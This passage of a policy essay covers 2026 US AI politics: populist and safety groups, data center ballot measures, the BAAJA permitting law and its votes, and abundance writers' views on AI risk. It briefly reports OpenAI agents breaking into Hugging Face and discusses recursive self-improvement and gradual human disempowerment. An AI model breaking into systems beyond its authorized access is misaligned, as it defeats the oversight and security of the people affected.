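### Humans First and Trump's base

Humans First, which wants an "America First AI policy", says it represents the voters who elected Trump. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's War Room program, co-founded it and took part in the New Orleans meeting. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, campaigned for Trump in 2016 and told Axios he was confident Trump would come to understand what his party's base wants.

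Critics accuse Humans First of astroturfing, saying it poses as a conservative grassroots organization while working with the left. People with anti-Trump signs came to its data center protests, and Barron responded that the MAGA movement had always grown by converting people. The group also employs Alex McCoy as "Head of Left Coalition".

Given McCoy's title, it is hard to accept that the group is hiding its ties to the left, but "grassroots conservative organization" is also an incomplete description. To prove that Humans First is a front, critics would have to show who funds and directs it. The group's own claim is just as hard to verify, since neither Barron's history with Trump nor the crowd at a protest shows what Republican voters think. Doug Fiefia's easy win in his Republican primary in Utah, after the White House opposed his AI bill, is better evidence. But that was one state senate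 race, and voters may have had other reasons to choose him.

### The dispute over a mass movement

By inviting populists, FLI took a side in a long argument within the AI safety field. Supporters of a mass movement say that experts working quietly with companies and officials have achieved too little. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how fragile the experts' successes have been. Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the European Union was set to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act.

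The field also has trouble drawing a crowd on its own. A March 2026 protest against the AI race, outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, drew a couple of hundred people at most. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes McCoy's conclusion that people will march about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, and that Congress will leave out the AI safety movement's concerns unless it allies itself with those people.

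McCoy also argued that the field could never match the industry's money. In the midterms, however, groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent more on federal races than Leading the Future did, which weakened that argument but not his argument about turnout.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, cites the example of Insulate Britain. The group made itself unpopular by blocking roads, but her organization's research suggests the protests drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK, which wants to halt advanced AI development, prefers the example of the campaign against slavery, which won over the British public quickly. Even so, 20 years passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the ban on the slave trade, far longer than AI campaigners have if Coxon's colleagues are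 right.

Anton Leicht, the Carnegie fellow who wanted a deal between AI safety advocates and the tech right, opposes a mass movement. He thinks the AI safety field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's mild support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He expects such a movement to be "captured by reductive overtones" and to promote unworkable or misguided proposals. A campaign that takes up every grievance about AI might also drop its demands about extinction risk, since data center bans and child safety laws attract more people.

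Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety, shares the worry. He says safety researchers and other opponents of AI can't agree even on the facts about some subjects, such as data centers' water use. An organizer at PauseAI's American branch, who came from environmental policy, says AI absolutely must not become as partisan as climate change.

Leicht also fears that the public will associate careful organizations with extremists. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat, and PauseAI condemned the attack. A year of peaceful protest can't fully undo such publicity. Supporters of a movement reply that decades of climate activism have led to little violence against oil executives, and that organized politics gives angry people an alternative to violence.

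Events since then support Leicht on what gets politicians' attention. A researcher's resignation and a chief executive's essay set off the September alarm, and both men had influence because they were experts. The Sanders–Casar ban is a fair example of the kind of proposal Leicht warned about. But extinction is still on the agenda. In November and December, members of Congress proposed putting government evaluators inside AI companies and requiring approval before release, the sort of measures safety researchers ask for.

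A group called Irreplaceable is now trying the popular approach with a single demand, a halt to all frontier AI development. It launched its campaign in early December with a budget of at least $1 million and modeled it on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Rogers believes climate groups can tolerate their disagreements because they share one overall goal. Irreplaceable has such a goal, but it is far more ambitious than anything in the main bills before Congress.

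### Party leaders and votes

After the alarm of September, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, who lead the Democrats in the House and Senate, called for urgent action. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said that the United States would lose the race with China if it regulated hastily, and that the laboratories should police themselves. Some Senate Republicans were more willing to legislate. John Thune, their leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would reportedly let the government ask a court to block a model's release.

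Voters are less divided than Johnson and Schumer. The Economist reports that eight in ten Americans support regulation even if it slows innovation, and 64 percent said in an AP-NORC poll in September that AI was developing too fast. But Democratic politicians disagree among themselves. The day before the Assembly, Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, an effort to repair the party's relations with the technology industry. Its funder, the investor Ron Conway, has also supported Leading the Future.

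Bipartisan sponsorship of the main frontier AI bills shrank after the midterms. In July, the FRONTIER Act had drawn its sponsors equally from both parties. Of the three leading proposals that followed the election, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor by early December. This was partly because the new proposals were stricter, and Democrats also needed fewer Republican votes than before. In the same week that Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

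In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision, but to pass a new law it would have to agree on specific rules. Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First Action, thinks a bipartisan bill would require compromise on how easily the government can shut a model down, and on whether to cover only catastrophic risks or also legal liability and children's use of chatbots. The second question would be hard for the coalition at the Assembly, because a narrow bill might attract more Republicans but would do little for the bereaved parents.

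Carson predicts that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 will support some kind of pause. If Republican candidates follow Trump instead, the two parties will hold the clearly opposite positions that usually come before a realignment. Voters who agree with Bannon about AI would then have to decide whether AI matters more to them than immigration.

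## Data center bans and the 2026 permitting law

Data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, set much of the abundance movement against many of the people who want AI regulated. They also draw bigger crowds than the risk of human extinction from AI. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, and nearly every result went against the industry. Thirty days later, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a permitting law that should speed up the approval of many power plants, power lines and data centers. Abundance groups had worked to pass it, and the members of Congress who sponsored AI safety bills split over it.

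### What people object to

The most common complaint is about electricity bills. A utility may have to build power plants, lines and substations to supply one large data center. If it spreads a $600 million upgrade over a million customers, each eventually pays $600 for equipment that serves someone else, and they still owe the remaining balance if the data center closes early. The New Republic credits anger over such costs with giving Democrats two seats on Georgia's utility commission in 2025. In Virginia the same year, John McAuliff unseated a Republican state legislator after working hard to tie his opponent to data centers. The district includes part of Loudoun County, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the country.

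Data centers pollute mainly through their power supply. Many run their own generators, and more than three-quarters of the on-site generating capacity now coming into service runs on natural gas. Diesel backup generators are even dirtier. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI began running a data center next to neighborhoods that already had bad air, without going through the permitting process. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, so some city council members didn't know what was going on.

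The effect on water supplies is harder to judge. Data centers use water for cooling, and opponents of a planned $7 billion project on Michigan farmland say it would endanger the local supply. But even critics of the industry disagree about how serious the problem is.

The question of who decides underlies all of these. A small town may have a part-time planning board and a month to assess a proposal from one of the world's richest companies. Gay Nicholson, who runs an environmental group in upstate New York, told reporters that towns with few staff were at the mercy of an "extractive industry" that makes other people rich.

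### New York's moratorium and the November ballot measures

National polls in early 2026 gave little indication of how the votes would go. In one, conducted for Politico by the polling firm Public First (not the AI safety network of that name), 37 percent of respondents supported data centers, 28 percent opposed them and 28 percent did neither. Republicans supported them by 45 percent to 26, while Democrats were narrowly opposed. The news site Heatmap found that 44 percent would support building a data center, fewer than would support a gas plant or a nuclear reactor. Most voters had heard nothing about the subject. But opinion was already shifting. In Morning Consult's polling, opponents of a construction ban led supporters by two points in October 2025, and a month later supporters led by five.

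Local governments were the first to pause new data center construction, including Prince George's County in Maryland, St. Charles in Missouri, and several counties in Georgia and Indiana. New York became the first state to do so in the summer of 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium by executive order. She had worked with Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had wanted three years. Axios reports that Gonzalez then toured the state, including Republican areas, to press Hochul to sign a bill with longer-lasting rules. Hochul was less sure than Gonzalez, and an executive order suited her because she can let it lapse without asking the legislature. The White House accused Democrats of wanting to weaken America in its race with China.

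Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states on November 3. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). The Nation's *Voters Just Rejected Data Centers and Big Tech* reports that most of the restrictions and bans passed by wide margins.

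These votes are a poor estimate of national opinion because measures usually reach the ballot in places where people are already angry about a particular project. They are much better evidence of how local people react to a proposal. People with no opinion about data centers in general tend to form one when a company wants to build nearby, and in 2026 they were nearly always opposed.

### Builders, opponents and AI safety advocates

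Abundance advocates mostly want data centers built and the electricity grid expanded to serve them. Inclusive Abundance, which organizes the movement's groups, published a report on the movement that lists AI as one of five core policy areas and leaves out public transit. The report describes AI's demand for electricity as an opportunity for energy policy, because a rich customer that needs electricity quickly can pay for lines and power plants that other people will also use. Derek Thompson compares this to a horse pulling a cart. The argument depends on data centers connecting to the grid, since other people can't use the power from a data center that has its own gas plant and no grid connection. Some politicians with strong housing records, such as Scott Wiener, would also attach conditions to new data centers.

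Opponents of data centers hold very different views of AI. On the right, Humans First tells Republicans to stop pretending the issue doesn't exist. Farmers worry about land, and progressives worry about the companies' power. Many neighbors would fight a distribution warehouse just as hard, whatever they think about superintelligence.

AI safety advocates have no common position on data center bans. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so anyone who wants AI to slow down has a reason to welcome whatever makes computing power scarcer. Advocates who want a mass movement, such as Alex McCoy, also have a political reason, because people turn out to protest data centers. Those who share Anton Leicht's doubts about such a movement see the protests as a distraction from extinction risk.

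Local bans look like a weak way to limit dangerous AI. A company that can't build in one county can build in the next, or in another country. A planning board can't tell from building plans whether the chips will be used to train a stronger model or to answer customers' questions. The bans also leave existing data centers running, whereas Vitalik Buterin's emergency cut in computing power would apply to computers that companies already own.

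A ban might also slow safety research, because companies with too few data centers would have less computing power for both that research and stronger models. A company racing its rivals would probably not protect the safety research. Bans across enough of the country could still delay the largest training runs, and someone who thinks every month of delay matters might reasonably support them. But local bans would not provide the outside tests or the way to shut models down that some safety advocates want.

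### Whether the boom refutes the abundance argument

The New Republic argues that data centers reveal a flaw in abundance thinking, which holds that the United States can't build because too many people can say no. Companies are building data centers rapidly, often over neighbors' objections, so the country evidently can build when a project has enough money behind it. Communities that have stopped or delayed data centers have used public meetings, air-quality standards and lawsuits, the same procedures that abundance writers blame for the housing shortage. The magazine presents Memphis as an example of what happens without those procedures. It also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that data centers are bidding up land and leaving less of it for homes.

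The New Republic concedes that apartments, power lines and data centers face different rules, and an abundance advocate could base a reply on that. A data center is a private building whose owner can look for a willing county, while a power line has to cross every county on its route. The median power project completed in 2025 had waited more than five years from its request for a grid connection, according to research cited in Freedom Bunker's *In Major Win For Nuclear Energy, Nearly Half Of Senate Democrats Join* (2026), and connecting a large data center can take five to ten years. Companies that won't wait that long burn gas on site. On this view, the dirty generators result from the shortage. In a statement quoted in Townhall's *'Huge Legacy Piece for Trump'* (2026), Representative Ritchie Torres of New York made the related point that natural gas has had easier federal permits since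 2005, so leaving the rules alone favors fossil fuels over renewables.

This answer works well for the grid but less well for Memphis, where the speed came from skipping a permit and the harm was the kind that the permit exists to prevent. A company might be less tempted to skip a process that took two months, but that is a guess about how Musk behaves. The answer is weakest on land, because legalizing apartments doesn't help much if a data center developer can outbid the apartment builder for the site.

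### What BAAJA changes

BAAJA is nearly 500 pages long. Its most important changes are to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. For years, opponents could use flaws in the study to stop or delay construction.

Under BAAJA, an agency has one year to finish a shorter review and two years for a full environmental impact statement, according to National Law Review. The agency needs the developer's consent to take longer, and the developer can go to court to enforce the deadline. Fewer projects need a review because the law exempts some, including those whose only federal involvement is a loan.

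Opponents now have 150 days to sue, down from six years for most NEPA cases. Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) explains that only people who commented during the review and allege direct harm can bring a NEPA claim, and that the case goes straight to an appeals court.

The permit stays in force even if the opponents win on NEPA. The court sends the study back to the agency, which gets up to 180 days to correct it, and the developer can keep building in the meantime. If an agency approves a pipeline without properly studying a wetland on the route, a court may rule six months later that the study was inadequate, but the trench may have gone through the wetland before the agency finishes a better one. Opponents can still ask a judge to halt work by showing that a project probably breaks some other law.

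Agencies also lose most of their power to revoke permits. This protects both wind farms and gas pipelines if a current or future president opposes them. If an agency cancels a permit in bad faith, the developer can recover up to half of what it has spent on construction. Energy companies can also sue over a pattern of unequal treatment, a response to the Trump administration's attempts to stop offshore wind. The president has said he won't approve wind turbines anyway, so that provision may soon be tested in court.

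Agencies will have to meet these deadlines with fewer staff. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank that preferred BAAJA to the existing system, estimates that the number of federal permitting staff has fallen by 20 to 30 percent since the start of 2025. The Nation, which opposed the law, argues that understaffing was already a main cause of delay. An understaffed agency will probably produce thin studies if developers are ready to sue over lateness and courts are unlikely to fault thin work. Abundance writers have complained for years that government has lost the ability to do complicated things, and BAAJA by itself doesn't restore that ability.

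### Data centers and the cost of the grid

A separate bill to recover the cost of grid upgrades from large electricity users fell three votes short of the 60 it needed on September 30 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress*, 2026). BAAJA took up the idea by directing the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines, to write rules on what data centers pay.

The September draft covered data centers that draw 20 megawatts or more, and a November rewrite extended the protections to those of every size. According to Freedom Bunker, which relies on the Bipartisan Policy Center and an investment bank for these details, the owners would pay for the power plants and lines that utilities build to serve them, as well as a share of the existing grid. They would still owe the money if they ended a contract early, so other customers would no longer have to pay these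 costs when a data center closes.

This answers the complaint about electricity prices better than it answers the other complaints. Hindustan Times' *US Senate passes bill to speed up, energy infrastructure projects* (2026) points out that the law does nothing about data centers' air pollution or water use. The law may even make the air dirtier for neighbors while lowering their electric bills, because a company can avoid the grid charges by generating its own power. The Nation notes that many developers already build private gas plants.

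BAAJA does not overturn the November results. Neither National Law Review nor Foley & Lardner lists any provision that overrides a town's zoning or a local ban. Data centers on federal land need federal environmental review, but those on private land often don't. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wanted to ban data centers from public land, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*. However, BAAJA reduces the power of states and tribes to block projects over water quality and makes it easier for federal officials to approve a transmission line that a state has refused.

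### Who supported the law

BAAJA's Senate authors were two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the chamber's best-known climate campaigners. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* reports that labor unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups supported the bill, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it.

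The abundance movement was more involved in the fight over the permitting law than in any of the fights over AI bills. The Institute for Progress, which Coefficient Giving helped found, worked to pass the law and called it the most ambitious attempt to streamline infrastructure permits in modern American history. Mother Jones (2026) repeats a report that John Arnold, the energy trader and Meta director, gave millions of dollars to groups that campaigned for it. Ezra Klein also supported the law.

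Mother Jones found that the major AI companies avoided public statements on the bill, while KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*, an NPR report, lists many big technology companies as supporters. Both can be true, since a company can lobby through a trade group. After the November votes, an endorsement from an AI laboratory might have lost the bill more support than it gained.

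Environmentalists disagreed about BAAJA. Evergreen Action, a climate group, supported the bill because it wanted clean energy built faster, while the Union of Concerned Scientists expected more pollution and doubted that renewables would gain. The effect on emissions is uncertain because it depends on what people build. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that the bill would cut US emissions by 4 percent by 2050 if it gets clean energy onto the grid. Kevin Kircher, an engineer at Purdue University, estimates that emissions would rise slightly. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists said both camps were betting that their own kind of project would win once building is easier.

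The campaign against BAAJA split part of the alliance that had defended state AI laws. Unions and the Center for Biological Diversity had both signed that summer's letter against federal pre-emption, but major unions wanted the construction jobs from BAAJA, while the center helped lead the opposition. In a leaked call with other green groups, the center's Brett Hartl said, "This is an effort to stop this bill, not to make it better." Regan (2026), who welcomed the law, quotes the call as proof of how far the abundance left has moved from its traditional allies, and suggests that its most promising partners may now be Republicans.

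That is at least half right. The movement's biggest success in Washington came under a Republican president and Congress, weeks before Democrats were due to take over. But KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) reports only 202 Republican votes for the bill in the House, short of a majority of the 425 members who voted, so it also needed Democratic votes to pass.

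### The votes

The Senate passed BAAJA 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. Most Democrats in each chamber voted no.

Democratic support shrank as the Senate bill advanced. Of the 47 senators who caucus with the Democrats, 22 voted to open debate on November 9, but only 15 voted for final passage. Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026) lists those who switched, including Raphael Warnock of Georgia, who cited local input on data centers among his reasons, and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who objected to the weaker role for tribes. Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, voted yes.

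In the House, support had grown since a similar bill, the SPEED Act, passed by 221 to 196 in December 2025. Common Dreams' *11 House Democrats Help GOP Pass 'Disastrous' Pro-Polluter Permitting Bill* names the 11 Democrats who voted for the SPEED Act. All 11 also voted for BAAJA, as did 35 other Democrats, although Hakeem Jeffries and the rest of the Democratic leadership opposed it. But the two bills differed. A late change to the SPEED Act protected Trump's cancellations of wind permits, and Heatmap's *The House Just Passed Permitting Reform. Now Comes the Hard Part* reports that the bill lost the clean power industry's support as a result. The extra votes therefore reflect a better offer to Democrats and perhaps also a change of mind.

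### How sponsors of AI bills voted

Democrats who sponsor frontier AI bills would likely have been unusually supportive of BAAJA if AI safety and abundance were becoming one political program, and unusually opposed to it if the safety cause were merging with the populist opposition to data centers.

The table covers sponsors of the main frontier AI bills, along with Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who want to ban superintelligence. It also includes Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who has sponsored frontier AI legislation, and Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the three senators who were negotiating a bill that autumn. The House names come from Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026), which lists all 46 Democrats who voted yes. The Senate names come from Bommarito Consulting and Common Dreams' *15 Senate Democrats Help Republicans Pass 'Giant Giveaway to Big Tech'*.

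| | Voted for BAAJA | Did not vote for BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Sanders | House: Trahan, Peters, Gottheimer. Senate: Klobuchar | House: Lieu, Casar, Subramanyam, Jacobs, Beyer. Senate: Schiff, Blumenthal, Sanders |
| Republicans | Senate: Cruz, Thune | Senate: Hawley |

The table leaves out the Republican sponsors in the House, including Jay Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran and Mike Lawler of New York. Each of the three probably voted yes, as 202 of the 213 Republicans who voted did, but the party total doesn't show how any individual voted. A Republican's yes vote would also show little beyond loyalty to Trump, who wanted the bill.

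The Democrats are more informative, because their party was divided.

| | AI bill sponsors in favor | Share | All who voted, in favor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Democrats | 3 of 8 | 38% | 46 of 211 | 22% |
| Senate Democratic caucus | 1 of 4 | 25% | 15 of 46 | 33% |

In the House, the sponsors supported BAAJA more often than other Democrats did, but in the Senate they supported it less often. Four of the 12 sponsors were in favor, compared with about three if they had voted at the same rates as their colleagues.

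The numbers are too small to support much more than that. Eight House Democrats picked at random would include three or more supporters of BAAJA about 24 percent of the time. Dropping Gottheimer reduces the sponsors' share from 38 percent to 29. In the Senate, one more yes vote would have raised the share from 25 percent to 50, and Richard Blumenthal nearly cast it. Common Dreams' *21 Senate Democrats Join GOP to End Debate* lists him among those who voted to advance the bill on November 16, three days before he voted against it. A moderate link between the two causes, in either direction, could easily go undetected. The votes do show that people who want strict AI laws neither always oppose faster construction nor always favor it.

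The vote count also doesn't show why members voted as they did. Josh Hawley, one of only two Republican senators to vote no, objected mainly that developers of power lines could take farmers' land, which has nothing to do with AI. He also complained that BAAJA favored data centers over farmers, and he has sponsored a bill to test advanced AI models, so hostility to large technology companies seems to play some part in both positions. Casar's Congressional Progressive Caucus praised the bill's provisions on transmission lines but opposed it over environmental law and tribal rights. Scott Peters, who leads a group of moderate Democrats, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act and defended BAAJA for speeding up construction and charging data centers for their power. He comes closer than anyone else in the table to the combination that Wiener offered in California, though he had worked on permits long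 before he sponsored an AI bill.

The same list of 46 names helps test the accusation that AI money bought the law. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, called the House "for sale" after a procedural vote on the bill. Think Big, the Democratic arm of the AI industry's largest super PAC network, had spent money supporting nine sitting House Democrats in that year's primaries. Of the nine, only Torres voted for BAAJA. At the party's overall rate, two would have, so the Democrats Think Big supported were, if anything, slightly less likely than the rest to vote for the bill. Nine people are too few to settle the matter, and oil and gas companies also made donations and had their own reasons to want the bill.

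## What abundance writers and organizations say about AI risk

Ezra Klein supported the permitting law, which should get data centers built sooner. A couple of months before it passed, he told his podcast audience that AI systems were "not acting reliably". The American Conservative's *The Left Is Right About AI* quotes the remark and describes Klein as helping to bring AI regulation into the mainstream. The writer, a senior editor who usually cites Klein to argue against him, agreed with him.

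Like Klein, Derek Thompson and Matthew Yglesias wrote about the danger of AI, both in September 2026. Other pro-growth writers think the alarm is overdone. Abundance organizations write mostly about supplying AI with electricity and computers.

### Derek Thompson on why the labs don't stop

In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) asks why people at the AI labs are building something they think might destroy the world. He wrote the opening a few hours before news broke that Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic, so the resignation didn't prompt his worry.

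Thompson's evidence is that the industry's actions don't match what it writes. In July, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signers included Dario Amodei, senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta, and OpenAI's chief scientist. Thompson observes that most people who write such warnings then go back to work, build stronger models and announce them in a tone close to bragging.

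Thompson compares them to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Those agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so people could check what they wrote against what they did. He imagines a future species reading the laboratories' essays and open letters in the same way. It would find people who kept writing that they shouldn't continue but continued anyway, and it would have to conclude that human beings were "delusional, misaligned" and convinced they had no choice.

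The comparison is partly a joke, but the behavior it mocks has a fairly ordinary explanation. A company that expects the others to continue would fall behind if it stopped alone, and would do little to reduce the danger. Its leaders can sign every open letter sincerely and still train the next model. The letters are therefore poor evidence of what the companies will do, which is a good reason to want rules from outside, though it doesn't determine which rules.

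The researchers most fear recursive self-improvement, which Thompson explains for people who think of a chatbot as a person living in the computer. As models become more capable, people can give them longer tasks. Eventually the task may be to train a better model with no human involved, and that model can then do the same job faster. Thompson also asks whether the fears are justified or rest on misconceptions about AI and China, so he isn't simply repeating the industry's view of itself.

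A month later, in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) wrote about mathematicians' grief after OpenAI had published hundreds of new results. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said OpenAI had "annihilated" his field. Thompson thinks physicists, economists, illustrators and writers may be next to feel this grief, but he does not believe that hundreds of millions of jobs will disappear within five years.

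### Matthew Yglesias and his friends in effective altruism

Yglesias, who published a book against restrictive zoning in 2012, is more charitable to the people Thompson describes. When he saw that Coxon had resigned, he didn't think much of it, because he had known for years that the laboratories employed people who thought their work might kill everyone. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) blames this misjudgment on "over-familiarity with the issue."

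In March 2021, Yglesias invited the journalist Kelsey Piper onto The Weeds, a policy podcast, to make the case for caring about AI safety. Piper was writing for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism. Soon afterward, Yglesias talked with Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, about why Karnofsky had turned to AI. Yglesias had known Karnofsky for years and had always taken him very seriously.

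One of the best-known advocates of new housing heard the AI safety case from effective altruists he trusted, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT and shortly before progress advocates and effective altruists argued about extinction on the Effective Altruism Forum. Karnofsky's organization had been funding YIMBY groups since 2015, so the two men already had housing in common. This contact is good evidence of a shared social circle, at least among writers and funders, but much weaker evidence about whether the people who attend planning meetings have ever met an AI safety researcher.

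Yglesias's main argument is that Coxon's resignation mattered so much because people believed him when they saw him act on his beliefs. Most people assume that anyone who thought AI was dangerous would stop building it. When Sam Altman, Amodei or Elon Musk warns about AI while running an AI company, the public therefore suspects marketing, or a plan to have the government write rules that suit the company. Some people on the left see the warnings as a distraction from jobs and discrimination.

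That doesn't mean everyone who is worried should quit, and Yglesias isn't sure they should. Fear of AI helped create the industry in the first place. In 2015 Google was far ahead, and Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit because they didn't want a self-interested company to own a dangerous technology. People who joined for that reason may think that leaving would hand the work to someone more careless. (Opinion has since turned against the "open" part of the name. Yglesias reports that safety advocates now mostly want private testing before a release.)

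Yglesias asks skeptics to argue about the risk itself instead of calling the people who worry about it weird. He admits they are weird, since only an eccentric would have devoted a career to superintelligence ten years ago, but he adds that they foresaw where the technology was going and that some became very rich. This is a good answer to ridicule, but it proves less than he suggests. People who correctly predicted that AI would become powerful and profitable could still be wrong that it will kill people, and so far only the first prediction has had a real test.

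He wants to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement", and he complains about people who use emotional manipulation to block any regulation. These views are compatible with wanting apartments built quickly. He has also recorded a podcast with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who attended the Pro-Human Assembly the day after the essay appeared.

### Ezra Klein's second thoughts about the good future

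Klein and Thompson open *Abundance* by imagining a morning in 2050, when clean energy is cheap and AI has raised productivity so much that most people finish a week's work in a few days. They are paid as much as before, because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge and everyone shares in the profits. In interviews quoted by the Revolving Door Project, Klein said he hoped the book would repair a relationship between liberals and technology that had become "dysfunctional".

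His emphasis has shifted since. In a May 2026 column, he complained that people talked almost entirely about preventing harm and neglected how AI could benefit the public. He argued that those benefits would need deliberate investment in data, financing and computing power. This is close to ordinary abundance thinking, in which the government decides what it wants more of and then removes whatever is in the way. This account of the column comes from an AI-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026).

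Klein was more worried by autumn. In the notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I.* (2026), he said he was struck by how afraid Gates seemed. Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, expected catastrophic cyberattacks and bioterrorism unless the government acted, and called the idea that the industry could regulate itself "insane". Ten days later, Klein presented the opposite view in another episode, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies for people to approach it in the same way.

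On October 18, Klein published a column in The New York Times that reads almost like a reply to the first pages of his own book. *Would You Press This Button?* sets aside the chance that AI destroys humanity and asks what happens if it goes as its investors hope. As an analogy for AI, it describes a button Americans could press to make China so advanced that Americans could barely understand what was happening at the frontier of science, business or world politics. In return they would get new medicines, cheap energy and lives of luxury, perhaps without having to work, but they could never take back control.

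Klein doubts that work will vanish, since people are good at finding things to do. He finds it easier to imagine people slowly losing control of society, which he calls "gradual disempowerment". He considers this more likely than a sudden takeover and harder to avoid. In his account, competition drives the process, because a company that lets AI make more of its decisions outperforms one that doesn't. An army that does the same becomes faster and deadlier, and an AI laboratory that lets its models build their successors gets ahead of its rivals. Each decision is reasonable for whoever makes it, and the process could continue even if every AI system stayed benevolent and did what people asked.

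His most personal example is his father, a mathematician who studied how electrons move through disordered crystals. Two central problems in that field had seemed out of reach until OpenAI's systems solved them in an afternoon. His father wrote that, for the first time, he was glad to be retired.

Klein's worry differs from the one in Charles Jones's model, where society trades growth against the chance that everyone dies. In Klein's scenario everyone survives and almost everyone gets richer, so it would be a complete success by Jones's equation, which has no term for being in charge. Someone who cares about being in charge could want to stop much earlier than Jones calculates, even if the extinction risk were zero.

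Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, objects that Klein looks at the problem from the top of the intellectual hierarchy. Fondacaro argues that most people already live in a world that others understand better than they do, so losing first place to a machine would hurt a small group of experts far more than everyone else. Fondacaro thinks the institutions and markets around AI matter more than how smart it gets. Klein partly anticipated this objection, noting that he can't follow his father's mathematics and asking what would change if nobody could. He answers that a frontier of knowledge belonging to machines feels fundamentally different to him, but he offers little argument for why it is.

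The point about competition is stronger because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about mathematics. People used to taking orders might still object if nobody could change the orders. But Klein offers no remedy, and Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer* reports that Klein's column ends without a clear answer.

### Pethokoukis and Ball, who are less alarmed

James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter Faster, Please!, accepts that superintelligence could arrive soon. But he rejects the scenario "AI 2040", the sequel to the widely read forecast "AI 2027". Its preferred plan is a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) criticizes the economics behind it.

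In the scenario, a "controlled" explosion makes the economy grow by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. If that means one year of 50 percent growth followed by five doublings, the economy would be 48 times as large at the end of 2037 as it was in 2031. Pethokoukis calls this absurd in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. He argues that the public would revolt long before then, and points out that Rhode Island has just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs. He suggests that one absurd premise discredits the rest of a scenario, just as juries may ignore a witness caught in one lie.

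Pethokoukis is probably right about the growth figures. But the rule is too broad, because the case for delay doesn't depend on them. An AI model can be dangerous long before businesses have worked out how to use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, needed only a computer network. In an interview Pethokoukis published the same week, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby said that the best models are improving at an extraordinary speed but that companies are adopting them more slowly. Pethokoukis's objection applies to the speed of adoption, not to the speed at which the models improve.

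Slower growth can even strengthen the case for caution. In Jones's logarithmic example, halving the growth rate from 10 percent to 5 cuts the optimal time to use AI from 40 years to zero, because the gains no longer outweigh the risk. Pethokoukis could reply that a less transformative AI would also be less dangerous. That may be true, but it is a claim about risk that his economic argument doesn't establish.

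He was angrier about New York's data center moratorium, which he thought would delight Chinese AI companies and the Chinese Communist Party. He divides the world into "Up Wing" people, who favor progress, and "Down Wing" people, who resist it, and he lists news of the AI backlash as "Down Wing". This division works for debates about power lines, but it has no obvious place for Yglesias, who wants more of nearly everything but does not want a race to self-improving AI.

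Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked at Stanford's Hoover Institution until 2024, disagrees with AI safety advocates about what kind of thing AI is. Ball's *2023*, an essay from March 2026 subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer", begins with his conviction that technology has been overwhelmingly good for people. He considers optimism about it a duty to the ancestors who built the tools we inherited. He also thinks AI probably matters more than most earlier general-purpose technologies, a category that includes electricity and the computer.

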